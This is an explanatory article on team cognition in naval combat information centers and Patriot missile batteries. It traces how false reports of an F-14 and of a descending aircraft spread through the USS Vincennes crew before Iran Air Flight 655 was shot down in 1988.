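# Crew and team cognition in combat information centers and missile batteries

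## The people, displays and voice circuits in a warship and a Patriot battery

A combat information center (CIC) is the room in a warship where the crew displays and interprets sensor data and directs the ship's weapons. Each crew member sits at a console, watches part of what the radars and radio receivers pick up, and reports it by voice, mostly over a headset. In a Patriot battery, a U.S. Army unit that fires surface-to-air missiles from mobile launchers, three people do similar work in a truck-mounted shelter. In both places, the person who decides to fire relies on a picture that several people and a computer have put together. The study of crew and team cognition covers how that picture forms, how a whole crew comes to believe one mistaken reading, and how crews catch such mistakes.

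Much of the public evidence comes from inquiries into accidents, especially those in which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. To judge whether anyone in those crews could have noticed a mistake, the reader needs to know which numbers each person could see.

### One aircraft, from radar to captain

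The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives the fullest public description of a cruiser's CIC in that period. The cruiser Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's combined system of radar, computers and missiles for tracking and engaging many aircraft at once. Suppose an aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield and turns toward such a ship.

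When the radar detects an object, the ship's command-and-decision computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. The crew has to work out what the object is. The radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, whatever its angle to the ship. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement to the investigation that nobody had ever promised that Aegis could identify aircraft types.

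The track also gets a four-digit track number, which crews use to refer to it. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, explains the numbering with the help of the Vincennes's former captain, Will Rogers. Ships that share tracks over a data link each have their own block of numbers, so the number shows which ship entered the track. The Vincennes had 4400 to 4576 and the frigate USS Sides had 3400 to 3576. When two ships report the same aircraft, the Aegis computer matches the two records and keeps a single number for both, without alerting the operators. According to Dotterway, the discarded number can then be reused for a different aircraft.

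An operator who wants details of a track "hooks" it. The standard console had a map-like display of the surrounding sea and air. Beside it was a character read-out, a small display that showed the hooked track's details as numbers. To hook an aircraft, the operator could roll a ball to move the cursor onto its symbol and press a button, or type its track number on a keypad. The two methods usually gave the same result, but if the aircraft's track number had changed, typing the old number called up whatever object now had that number.

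The character read-out showed the track number, identity, grid position, course, speed, altitude, bearing, range, any replies from the aircraft's transponder, and a measure of tracking quality. The investigators' list of its contents does not include whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, an operator presumably had to read the altitude at least twice and remember the first reading.

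IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a mode and a code. The investigation's glossary assigns Mode II to military aircraft and Mode III to civilian ones, but any aircraft, including a fighter, can answer in Mode III, so a Mode III reply rules out very little. A Mode II reply is much stronger evidence of a military aircraft, especially if intelligence has already linked its code to a particular type. The absence of a Mode II reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is not military. Crowe pointed out that Iranian F-4 fighters had threatened U.S. ships in April 1988 without answering in any mode. A Mode C reply carries the aircraft's own altitude reading, which the ship can use to check its radar.

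On the Vincennes these replies reached the crew by two routes. The computer made its own queries and always tied the replies to a track. The identification supervisor, the crew member who queried aircraft by IFF and proposed an identity, also had a separate indicator, and the replies on it did not always belong to the hooked track. The indicator received replies only from within a "range gate", a window that the operator placed over one area and had to move by hand. If the operator hooked an aircraft over an airfield and then forgot to move the gate, the indicator would keep receiving replies from the airfield as the aircraft flew away. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the hooked track.

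The identification supervisor could compare the aircraft with an airline timetable, and the electronic-warfare operators could report whether their receivers had picked up a radar signal from it. Once somebody had settled on an identity, a display operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens at the front of the room. The screens then showed everyone the identity without the evidence for it.

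### Who could see the altitude

Four large screens, each 42 inches square, were the main source of visual information for the captain and the senior officers around him. The screens showed symbols for ships and aircraft, lines for course and speed, coastlines and air lanes, but could not show altitude in real time. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an officer had to select ("hook") its symbol and read the figures, or ask someone who had.

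| Role on the Vincennes | Task | What the person could see directly |
|---|---|---|
| Identification supervisor | Queried aircraft by IFF and proposed an identity | Character read-out, separate IFF indicator |
| Tactical information coordinator | Managed track data and reported on it by voice | Character read-out |
| Ship's air-warfare coordinator | Ran the ship's air-defense consoles | Character read-out, separate IFF indicator |
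| Force air-warfare coordinator (call sign Golf Whiskey) | Advised the captain on air threats | Large screens, character read-out |
| Captain | Decided whether to fire | Large screens, and a character read-out he did not normally use |

The first three sat together in a part of the room the crew called "air alley". Golf Whiskey sat to the captain's left, and the tactical action officer, who directed the ship's weapons and movements on the captain's behalf, sat to his right. Rogers told the investigators that he left the character read-out to operators who were better trained to read it. This was a sensible division of labor, and it meant that he heard altitudes from other people instead of reading them himself.

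The crew spoke over voice nets, shared internal audio circuits on which several people talk and listen. On the Vincennes, net 15 was reserved for the captain, the tactical action officer, the tactical information coordinator and a few other coordinators, but other stations could connect to it. On 3 July many did, and the crew had to move between nets 15 and 16 as the sound deteriorated. Dotterway describes static, garbled words and low volume. Because everyone on a net hears every report, many people can correct a false one, but they can also adopt it.

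How a captain uses the reports depends on the command arrangement. The Vincennes used command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander objects. This arrangement exists because air defense is fast, and a captain who had to approve every query and label would delay the crew. Its weakness is that subordinates can't tell from silence whether the captain agrees or is looking at something else.

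Rogers had also changed the organization for the Persian Gulf. Normally the ship's air-warfare coordinator would have run the air picture under the tactical action officer. Rogers gave that work to a second officer fully qualified as a tactical action officer, who sat beside him as Golf Whiskey. This gave the captain an experienced adviser, but according to U.S. Department of Defense investigators, it made the ship's coordinator "largely" a console operator. Golf Whiskey also had to talk to the regional commander by radio, which left less capacity to assess any one aircraft independently.

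People disagree about how much checking anyone can demand under these conditions, and Crowe's endorsement contains both sides. He wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle and that a captain must rely on his team. He also wrote that one of the two air-warfare coordinators should confirm important reports, particularly those that change the situation just as the captain is close to firing. The two positions are compatible if a crew has the skill to recognize the few reports that deserve a second look.

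### The Patriot crew and the battalion above it

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and an engagement control station, the shelter from which the crew controls both. During an air battle the control station is the only part of the firing battery with people in it. The crew consists of a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist, according to White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, an Air Force feature on a battalion in the Gulf region. The tactical control officer is in charge. When that officer authorizes fire, an enlisted operator launches the missile (U.S. Army, *MOS 14E*, 2019).

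In a Patriot battery, the computer does more of the identifying than it did on the Vincennes. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army field manual, describes the sequence. The radar detects and tracks an object and sends the data to the weapons control computer in the shelter. The system then classifies the object as unknown, friendly or hostile. A hostile object can be engaged, and the computer sends the launch command to a chosen launcher.

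The crew's role depends on the mode. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides based on open sources, distinguishes a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew responds to prompts from the system, from an automatic mode, in which the system engages without crew input. Semi-automatic engagements therefore need someone's consent. In automatic mode, someone must object in time to stop an engagement, which puts the crew in roughly the position of a captain who commands by negation, with a computer as the subordinate.

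A battalion oversees several batteries and has its own control shelter, where a tactical director and an assistant work at consoles. The battalion's computer gathers tracks from its batteries, neighboring battalions and higher headquarters. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), when these sources identify an aircraft differently, the computer resolves the conflict using IFF replies and "passive" evidence, which does not require the aircraft to respond. It also ranks targets other than ballistic missiles and selects a battery for each. Depending on the mode, it then issues engagement commands itself or waits for the operator, who can override any engagement it starts.

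Data links carry the tracks between battery and battalion, and people talk over two voice circuits. The tactical control officer speaks with the tactical director on the circuit for intelligence and radar reports, which the Army also uses for questions of identity. Their assistants speak with each other on the engagement circuit. The officer may therefore hear a doubt about an aircraft's identity on one headset while the assistant hears an order to engage it on another, and the two, who share a small shelter, have to combine what they hear.

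First Lieutenant Justyne Foster, a tactical control officer, told White that Patriot operators can have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to engage, and that higher echelons are responsible for telling the crew what is a threat. A report passes through fewer people in a Patriot battery than in a cruiser, and fewer people might question it. The battery relies on the battalion for a second opinion, but the independence of that opinion depends on where the battalion got its data. If the battalion's track came from the battery's own radar, the two will agree even when the track is wrong.

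### What a crew knows together

Researchers have a vocabulary for these situations, and its terms sound more alike than they are.

*Team cognition* is a broad term for the knowledge spread across a crew and the communication members use to combine it. In a CIC, the identification supervisor may know how an aircraft answered an IFF query, while an electronic-warfare operator knows that it has emitted no radar signal. A sound judgment about the aircraft requires both facts, but at first no one person has both.

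A *shared mental model* is overlapping knowledge of the task, the equipment and one another's roles that lets team members anticipate needs. A tactical information coordinator who knows that the captain's large screens don't show altitude will report it without being asked. The model covers how the team and its equipment work, so a crew can share an excellent one and still be wrong about the aircraft. It can even help an error persist, because when everyone knows that a certain operator reads the figures well, nobody feels the need to check them.

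*Team situation awareness* is the extent to which each crew member knows the current facts that his or her own job requires, in time to use them. A captain does not need the grid position of an approaching aircraft but does need to know whether it is climbing. If a read-out in air alley shows the correct altitude but the captain believes a different one, the team lacks situation awareness even though the information is on the ship.

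In *closed-loop communication*, the sender addresses a report to a particular person, the receiver repeats it back, and the sender confirms it. In a CIC, the tactical information coordinator would call Golf Whiskey, give a track number and an altitude, hear both repeated, and confirm them. U.S. Department of Defense investigators found that operators on the Vincennes knew the standard way to call a particular station but did not always use it. Repeating a message back catches a figure the receiver misheard but not one the sender misread, because the sender believes the wrong number and confirms it when the receiver repeats it.

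*Dependent reports* seem to confirm one another but come from the same source, or from people who have heard one another. If one operator calls an aircraft a fighter over the net and two others repeat the word, the captain hears three reports based on a single observation.

### Error in the machine, in the reading, in the relay

Three kinds of error can give a crew a false belief. In a machine error, the data are wrong before anyone looks at them, for instance because the computer has merged two aircraft into one track or classed a friendly aircraft as hostile. In a reading error, the data are right but a person reads the wrong figure or attaches a figure to the wrong aircraft. In a relay error, the person reads correctly but the message changes on its way to the listener, for instance because static drowns out a word, or because the speaker gives a range without its unit and the listener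 takes it for an altitude.

Relay errors, reading errors and machine errors need different remedies. Closed-loop communication works against relay errors. A second person who looks at the same read-out may catch a reading error. After a machine error, that person will see the same wrong number, so the crew needs a different sensor or an outside source.

The records left behind also differ. The Vincennes's data tapes recorded the computer's data on each track second by second, and investigators could compare this with testimony from the Sides. The tapes also recorded the button presses of many console operators, but not those of the captain, Golf Whiskey or the tactical action officer. Such tapes can't show how an operator interpreted a figure on the display. To tell whether someone misread a figure or relayed it wrongly, investigators therefore need voice recordings or the memories of the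 people involved, who already know how the event ended by the time anyone interviews them.

Some cases fall between operator error and equipment error. When an IFF indicator shows a genuine reply from an aircraft at the airfield and the operator attributes it to the one approaching the ship, the equipment has worked as designed. The operator has misread it, though the design makes that mistake easy. A Patriot crew that accepts a "hostile" classification on its display has read the display correctly. If the classification is wrong, the error began in the machine, and the remaining question is whether the crew had other evidence within reach and time to use it.

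## The Vincennes investigation: how two false reports passed through the crew

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Airliners shared the airfield with Iranian fighters. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the cruiser destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain and his advisers wrongly believed that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter and that it was descending toward them, although the ship's computer had the correct figures throughout.

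*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed from takeoff until the missiles hit and answered IFF queries only in Mode III, with the code 6760. The version of the report released in 1988 has many deletions. A less redacted version restores some of the deleted text and gives the times of the last events to the second. Using both versions, a reader can trace each false report part of the way from person to person.

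### The tapes and the crew's memories

The investigators gave all times in Z (Greenwich) time. They took altitudes, ranges, IFF replies and most button presses from the tapes. The rest came from logs, radio recordings and interviews, and the investigators had to estimate when some remembered events happened. The middle column below is therefore much more reliable than the right-hand one. Ranges are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

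| Time (Z) | The airliner on the tapes | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | Takeoff; 47 miles, 900 feet | Talk of a "possible F-4" or an "F-14" |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; Mode III only | Identification supervisor announces Mode II-1100 and an F-14 |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer calls out "possible COMAIR"; a display operator recalls 8,000 feet and descending |
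| 0652 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Several people recall the start of a descent |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Golf Whiskey hears continuous reports of falling altitude |
| 0654 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet; hit at 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Various people recall 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

The captain turned the firing key at 0654:05. The first missile left the ship 17 seconds later and hit at 0654:43.

Early on, crew members mostly remembered the aircraft as higher than the tapes show. Golf Whiskey, the force air-warfare coordinator who sat beside the captain, recalled an altitude of 9,800 feet at a range of 38 to 40 miles, while a recorded radio warning at 40 miles gave 4,000 feet. For the last minute, almost everyone remembered the aircraft as thousands of feet lower than the recorded altitude.

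### How the airliner became an F-14

The crew began talking about fighters when the aircraft took off, before anyone had announced a military IFF reply. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, recalled hearing of a "possible F-4". He radioed "Padre", apparently the code word for an F-4, on a circuit shared with other ships. Golf Whiskey and the man who read out warnings on the international distress frequency remembered hearing "F-14" instead.

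Both of them thought the report had come from the ship's signals space, where specialists listened to foreign transmissions. The specialist there testified that he had not reported an F-14. According to Fogarty's less redacted text, the signals space probably did raise the first alert, but the crew's belief that it had done so was enough to give the aircraft a positive identification. One reason Golf Whiskey gave for regarding the aircraft as a threat was that the signals space had given him nothing to negate the F-14 report. If the specialist's testimony was accurate, he had not made that report and may not have known that anyone expected him to withdraw it.

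The IFF reading came next. The identification supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. He did not move the range gate on his separate IFF indicator, which kept collecting replies from around the airfield. A ship more than 40 miles away might not ordinarily receive signals from a transponder on the ground, but that morning the weather had created a duct, a layer of air that traps radio waves near the surface and carries them unusually far. At some point the indicator showed a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used.

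Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at the airfield, perhaps an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport, could have sent the reply, though nobody established which one. The explanation is still good because it accounts for both a real signal and its attachment to the wrong aircraft, and the tapes confirm how long the supervisor left the track hooked. The airliner was an unlikely source, since Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment and the main computer recorded no Mode II reply from it.

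The supervisor also remembered a Mode III code of 6675, but the tapes show 6760. Fogarty attributed this to imperfect recall. The indicator may instead have shown 6675, since a gate left at the airfield would pick up another aircraft's civilian code as readily as its military one.

At about 0650 the supervisor announced his reading over net 15/16, the voice circuit of the captain and the senior coordinators. In Fogarty's timeline, he reported a "possible F-14" to "all stations". General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, who had appointed Fogarty and wrote the first endorsement of the findings, quoted the supervisor as saying "Mode II-1100, breaks as F-14". That wording presents the identification as a conclusion rather than a guess. Whichever wording he used, others were soon passing on the identification without qualification. Within about a minute, Golf Whiskey had told the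 regional headquarters in Bahrain of an inbound Iranian F-14, a display operator had labeled the symbol on the large screen "F-14", and the tactical information coordinator had radioed "Astro", the code word for an F-14.

The warnings recorded at 0651 show the crew partway through this change. They addressed an "Iranian fighter" on the military distress frequency, but in the same minute they addressed an "unidentified aircraft" on the international distress frequency and told it, "Your identity is not known".

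Several people looked for other evidence, but none of it changed the identification of the aircraft as an F-14. After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. The second check was proper and its result correct, but an F-14 could also answer in Mode III, so the result fit either identity. Crist noted that he and Golf Whiskey remained convinced it was an F-14 although the Mode II reply never came back. They gave that single reply more weight than all the later queries.

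The identification supervisor had also checked the airline timetable when the track first appeared. Flight 655 was listed, but it took off 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the Navy, adds that the room was dark and that the ship and the airport kept different time zones. The time difference alone does not explain why the supervisor missed the flight, because someone who forgot to convert would have found a close match. The timetable gave 0950 Iranian time, and by Cox's account the airliner took off at 0947 ship's time.

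The large screen also made the aircraft's path look odd, because it showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. The airliner was three or four miles from the center, well inside the airway. Captain Will Rogers had seen other airliners keep to the center line, and he took the offset as a reason to doubt that this aircraft was an airliner.

At 0651 the tactical information coordinator told the carrier USS Forrestal that the track was an F-14, and the carrier replied that it held the track. This meant only that the carrier had the track on its screen, not that it had identified the type of aircraft, though the reply may have seemed to offer outside support. The carrier's own radar plane never detected the airliner and knew of it only through the data link with the other ships. If the carrier's track came the same way, its reply was a dependent report, based on data that the Vincennes and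 the frigate USS Sides had sent out.

### Who reported a descent

Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to Captain Rogers on net 15 were correct until 0653:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. By that timing, Rogers turned the key only 20 seconds later. Admiral Crowe, who wrote the second endorsement, put the interval at 20 to 30 seconds.

The tactical information coordinator was the main person reporting that the aircraft was descending. He testified that it had been at 11,000 feet at 15 miles, which agrees with the tapes. He reported a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at nine. The captain had already given the order to fire by the last report. Crist called the reports impossible to explain logically, because the coordinator's character read-out would have shown the altitude rising.

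Others remembered the descent starting earlier. The man who read out the warnings on the military distress frequency testified that the aircraft started descending at a range of between 25 and 20 miles. He said he announced this on another internal circuit, net 12, without giving a track number, and that the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator had also noticed the descent. The man beside him, who read out the international warnings, did not recall hearing the announcement on net 12.

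The recorded warnings make his account hard to accept. The warning on his frequency at 0651 gave an altitude of 7,000 feet, and the next one, at 0652, gave 9,000. According to the tapes, the aircraft passed 9,000 feet between 25 and 22 miles out. So a correct and rising altitude went out on his own circuit over the same stretch where he later said the descent began. He may have misread a later figure, or his memory may have moved the descent to an earlier time.

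The missile system supervisor also recalled a falling altitude at 20 miles. The officer who wrote the ship's situation reports and the radar system controller both recalled hearing of one. The controller remembered that the target had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet by the time it was 12 miles away. According to Fogarty's less redacted text, he pointed out that his console had no altitude read-out. He could only have been repeating what somebody else had said.

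Crowe wrote that three other watchstanders had supported the tactical information coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, and that it was not clear they had reached it independently. This caution is needed because a count of everyone who "knew" about the descent would include the radar system controller, who had no way to see it. The investigation also cannot show that any of the others read a false altitude from a display before hearing about one.

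Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had either misread his display or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The investigation's medical advisers suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort data to fit the story they expect. Other accounts, including Cox's, blame a track number that the computer had given to another aircraft.

### The crowded net and the gap in air alley

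Both reports could reach the captain directly over Net 15/16. The extra stations on the net that day included the identification supervisor, the electronic-warfare operators, the radar system controller and the report writer. Fogarty found the net so heavily loaded that people had trouble getting information across.

Standard procedure was to call a particular station first, which makes one person responsible for answering a report, but the crew did not always follow it. The identification supervisor addressed his report to "all stations", so no particular person had to ask him how many replies he had seen or where his gate was. A crowded circuit also favors whoever keeps talking. The tactical information coordinator told the investigators that he took "every open shot" on the net because he feared that the officers had become absorbed in the gun battle and were forgetting the aircraft. He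 was trying to anticipate what the others needed, as a good team member does. By the end, according to Crist, he was reportedly yelling.

He had reason to worry. The forward gun had jammed at 0650, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its after gun to bear on the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles in the CIC. The captain's attention stayed mainly on the boats.

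Golf Whiskey was supposed to watch the air for him, but his radio reports to headquarters had to cover the surface battle as well as the air, and to include what the Sides and another frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, could see. Fogarty recommended that the Navy remove this radio job from the position, because it had left Golf Whiskey less able to assess the airliner himself. The radio work may also have made him less willing to question the identification, because once he had told an admiral's staff that an F-14 was approaching, he would have had to correct himself in front of them.

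The ship's air-warfare coordinator, who sat in "air alley" with the two petty officers, was the other person in a position to catch a mistake, and he had the altitude in front of him. But he was also the weak point in the organization. He had not completed the formal qualification for his post, and Crist described him as an inexperienced officer who had learned on the job.

The button presses recorded on the tapes show that from 0652 the missile system supervisor tried more than 20 times to assign a guidance radar to the target. The system rejected the requests because the coordinator had not finished his part of the authorization. The coordinator's console displayed a message to select a weapon, but he pressed "engage" or "assign" instead, received the same message and tried again. He found the right button three seconds after the captain had turned the key. The crew later said the target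 descended during these two minutes, when the coordinator probably had little attention left for its altitude.

Fogarty's medical advisers thought that the tactical information coordinator (TIC) had seen a weak leader in that seat and had taken the lead himself. He was a petty officer with a strong view of the situation, and on a net where many people were listening, "TIC's reports were accepted by all." Crist drew a similar conclusion about the organization, that Rogers had gained an adviser but lost a double check on information from air alley when he moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him.

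### A senior officer who trusted his juniors

On the Vincennes, the juniors spoke up and the senior officer, Golf Whiskey, believed them, so the error does not fit the familiar explanation that juniors keep quiet in front of their seniors. Golf Whiskey had served on the ship for five years and had a character read-out directly in front of him, but he reported the descent to the captain as fact without looking at the read-out. He explained that he had worked with these operators and that they were reliable, and said, "I had no reason to doubt them."

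Crist thought he should have had one. The tone of the reports was increasingly frantic, and a quick look at the read-out would have shown that the altitude was rising. He would have needed an earlier reading to see the rise, but any figure above 12,000 feet would have been hard to reconcile with a fighter that had been diving for several miles.

The same kind of trust led more senior officers to accept the report. Rogers told the investigators that his confidence in his adviser had confirmed to him that the aircraft was a threat. In Bahrain, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander, agreed that the ship could engage as long as it warned the aircraft first. He had no live data link and could not check the identification in the time available. Fogarty listed Less's confidence in Rogers and in the Aegis system among the reasons he agreed. The required warning was a safeguard, but Less's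 approval added no new information about the aircraft.

Each of these men had reason for his trust. Rogers had trained with this team, and he did not simply do what it recommended. He had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, and his adviser asked him to do so, but he held off because the electronic-warfare operators had detected no radar signal from an F-14. He evidently recognized that this evidence was independent of the rest. It was also ambiguous, since an F-14 can fly with its radar off. None of the three American ships detected the airliner's weather radar either.

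### The people who read the aircraft correctly

At about 0651 an officer in the Vincennes's CIC saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told the captain, Rogers, and Golf Whiskey that it was "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, an independent association, names the officer as Lieutenant William Montford and places him right behind Rogers. Rogers had stationed an officer there to keep a record of events, and that officer, who may well have been Montford, had no console but could see Golf Whiskey's read-out. The large screens could not show altitude, so Montford had presumably read it from somebody's console.

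Montford's warning corrected both the type of aircraft and its direction, and it reached the two people who most needed it about three minutes before the launch. A raised hand acknowledged the warning, but this confirmed only that the listener had heard it. Nobody asked Montford what he had seen or took responsibility for checking whether he was right. Crowe remarked that no one else in the room disputed the F-14 label. Several people had repeated that label, and it was written on the screen. The investigation does not record that Montford raised the point again.

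At about 0651, an operator on the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, also identified the aircraft correctly. The operator queried it, read a civilian code in the 6700s and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and judged it to be a "HAJ flight", the crews' name for this regular service. A second crew member remembered the same judgment and said they had both reported it to the frigate's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling in the room about an airliner at around 0653.

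The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, told the investigators he had judged that the track was not a threat because it was not heading for his ship, it was emitting no radar signal, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships and had never done so before. In 1992 interviews for the Naval Institute article, he added that the aircraft was climbing and slow. He had also ordered his crew to point a missile-guidance radar at it. Iranian military aircraft normally turned for home when that happened, but this one flew on.

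Then Carlson heard Rogers announce that he meant to shoot. Carlson went through his reasons again and began to wonder what he had missed. Rogers's ship was an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team on board. "He must know something I don't know," Carlson remembered thinking. He was still doubting his judgment when the Vincennes fired, and he learned only afterwards that his own operators had recognized a commercial code. Carlson accepted some responsibility. He said he might have told Rogers that the aircraft was an airliner if he had pushed for another evaluation and his men had come forward.

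Carlson's own account is that he thought the aircraft was a harmless F-14, though Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be a civilian airliner and kept this to himself. By his own account, Carlson had accepted the Vincennes's identification and rejected only the conclusion that the aircraft was dangerous, while men a few steps away had rejected the identification itself. Together, the crew of the Sides had all the information needed for a correct assessment but did not combine it in time.

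His later account needs some caution because by 1992 he was in a public quarrel with Rogers. In September 1989 he had criticized the Vincennes in the Naval Institute's magazine for a lack of restraint, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. The 1988 findings record that he evaluated the track as no threat, so he did not invent that later, but there is only his word for what he thought when he heard Rogers's announcement.

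The comparison between the ships is imperfect because the crew of the Sides had an easier problem. The airliner was going to pass their ship at a distance but was flying almost straight at the Vincennes, and the Sides was not in a gun battle. The comparison still establishes that an ordinary frigate's equipment could show the civilian code and the climb, and that operators could draw the right conclusion from them in the same few minutes.

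The code may even have reached the Vincennes by voice. At 0653 the Sides broadcast a last warning on the international distress frequency, apparently addressing the aircraft by its code, Mode III 6760. The Vincennes's talker was about to speak on that frequency when he heard another ship issue a challenge. By then the people around him no longer took a Mode III reply as evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14.

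### Crist and Crowe on the last report

Crist and Crowe read the same findings but differed over how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought Golf Whiskey's last report that the aircraft was descending rapidly toward the ship "may have been pivotal". He issued Golf Whiskey a letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. He still thought Rogers had decided correctly on the facts he had.

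Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude alone would have decided the matter. Even at 13,000 feet, he argued, an aircraft nine miles away was low enough to attack. It had left a military airfield during a battle, was closing on the ship and had not answered warnings, and the captain had very little time. Rogers had testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many. Crowe took the same view of the F-14 label. Without it, he reasoned, the crew would still have had an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft and would probably have acted no differently. He said at the press conference that all the mistakes together "do not change the picture in a decisive way", according to the Los Angeles Times report *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the censure.

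The two men were partly answering different questions. Crowe's argument is mostly about whether a captain could have justified firing without the false reports, while Crist was asking what led Rogers to fire. What happened between 20 and 10 miles somewhat supports Crist's answer to that question. Rogers had been ready to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait. Over the next ten miles he received no better evidence of what the aircraft was, but he heard that it was descending and speeding up. However, the aircraft was also nearing the end of the range at which his defenses worked best, and this alone might have forced the same choice a few seconds later.

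Crowe's argument is weaker on the label, because he assumed that the officers would have treated an unidentified aircraft just like an F-14. If the screen had still read "unidentified", Montford's "possible COMAIR" would have suggested an identity when the officers had none, instead of contradicting the one they already had. Fogarty's own opinion lies between the endorsements. He thought Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's data, and the evidence does not support a firmer conclusion.

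### Evidence the investigators lacked

The tapes contain nothing from the captain's or Golf Whiskey's consoles. Crist's criticism that Golf Whiskey never checked the altitude therefore depends on testimony, as does any claim about which track the captain had hooked.

The voice evidence is just as uneven. Fogarty's less redacted text lists the circuits that the ship's recorders captured, including both distress frequencies, the link to headquarters and the circuit on which the tactical information coordinator said "Padre" and "Astro". The list omits nets 12, 15 and 16. The recordings are therefore a good record of what the crew told the outside world, but a poor one of the internal conversations through which both false reports spread. They cannot show how often the coordinator reported a descent, in what words, or who spoke first.

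The investigators had to rely on witnesses' memories to fill these gaps. They began preliminary interviews on 6 July and held hearings from 13 to 19 July, when everyone knew that the aircraft had been an airliner. The medical advisers arrived after the hearings had closed. Even witnesses who had been right at the time misremembered figures. The tactical action officer of the Sides remembered the airliner at about 10,000 feet soon after takeoff, when it was at about 2,500. According to the Naval Institute article, at least four people in the Vincennes's CIC testified that the airliner had taken off to the northeast, though it took off to the southwest, and Fogarty did not resolve the contradiction.

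Some of the false memories also resemble one another too closely to be separate mistakes. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, at ranges from six to 15 miles. The tapes record that altitude only 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Fogarty used this to explain one man's recollection. It could explain others too, if people watched the figures after the hit and later remembered seeing them before it. They could also have picked up the number from one another, and testimony given days later is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

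The ship's report that evening, at 1630Z, gave the same figures: 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots, Mode II-1100, Mode III-6675. By then the headquarters in Bahrain had known for hours that an Iranian airliner was overdue in Dubai. The crew's account then reached Washington, where Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). Correcting his statement required the data tapes, which analysts in Virginia received on 6 July.

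## The dispute over why the airliner was reported as descending

The data tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, but not why people in the Vincennes's CIC told the captain that it was descending. Rear Admiral Fogarty's medical advisers blamed stress and expectation. Fogarty also suggested that someone had confused two numbers on the character read-out. Captain Will Rogers later argued that a crew member had correctly read the altitude of a different aircraft. These explanations can be partially tested against the figures the crew reported, because each predicts different wrong figures.

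The table compares some of the crew's reports and memories with the tapes, using the timeline in Fogarty's findings. Ranges are in nautical miles.

| Crew member | What he reported or remembered | The airliner on the tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Talker on the military distress frequency | 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then a descent | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, climbing |
| Tactical information coordinator | 11,000 feet at 15 miles, then 10,000 feet at 10 miles | 11,000 feet at 15 miles, then 12,950 feet at 10 miles |
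| Talker on the international distress frequency | 7,800 feet and 450 knots, just before the last warning | About 11,000 feet and 371 to 382 knots |
| Identification supervisor | 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots | About 12,000 feet, climbing, at 380 knots |
| Missile system supervisor | 7,000 feet at 6 miles when the missiles hit | 13,500 feet at 8 miles when the missiles hit |

### Stress and an expected attack

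The advisers applied "scenario fulfillment" to the tactical information coordinator, who had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was flying toward the ship and ignoring its warnings. They reasoned that someone this certain may reject figures that don't fit and misperceive others until everything seems consistent. By their account, he perceived a dive because an attacking fighter might well dive. General Crist called this the most reasonable explanation.

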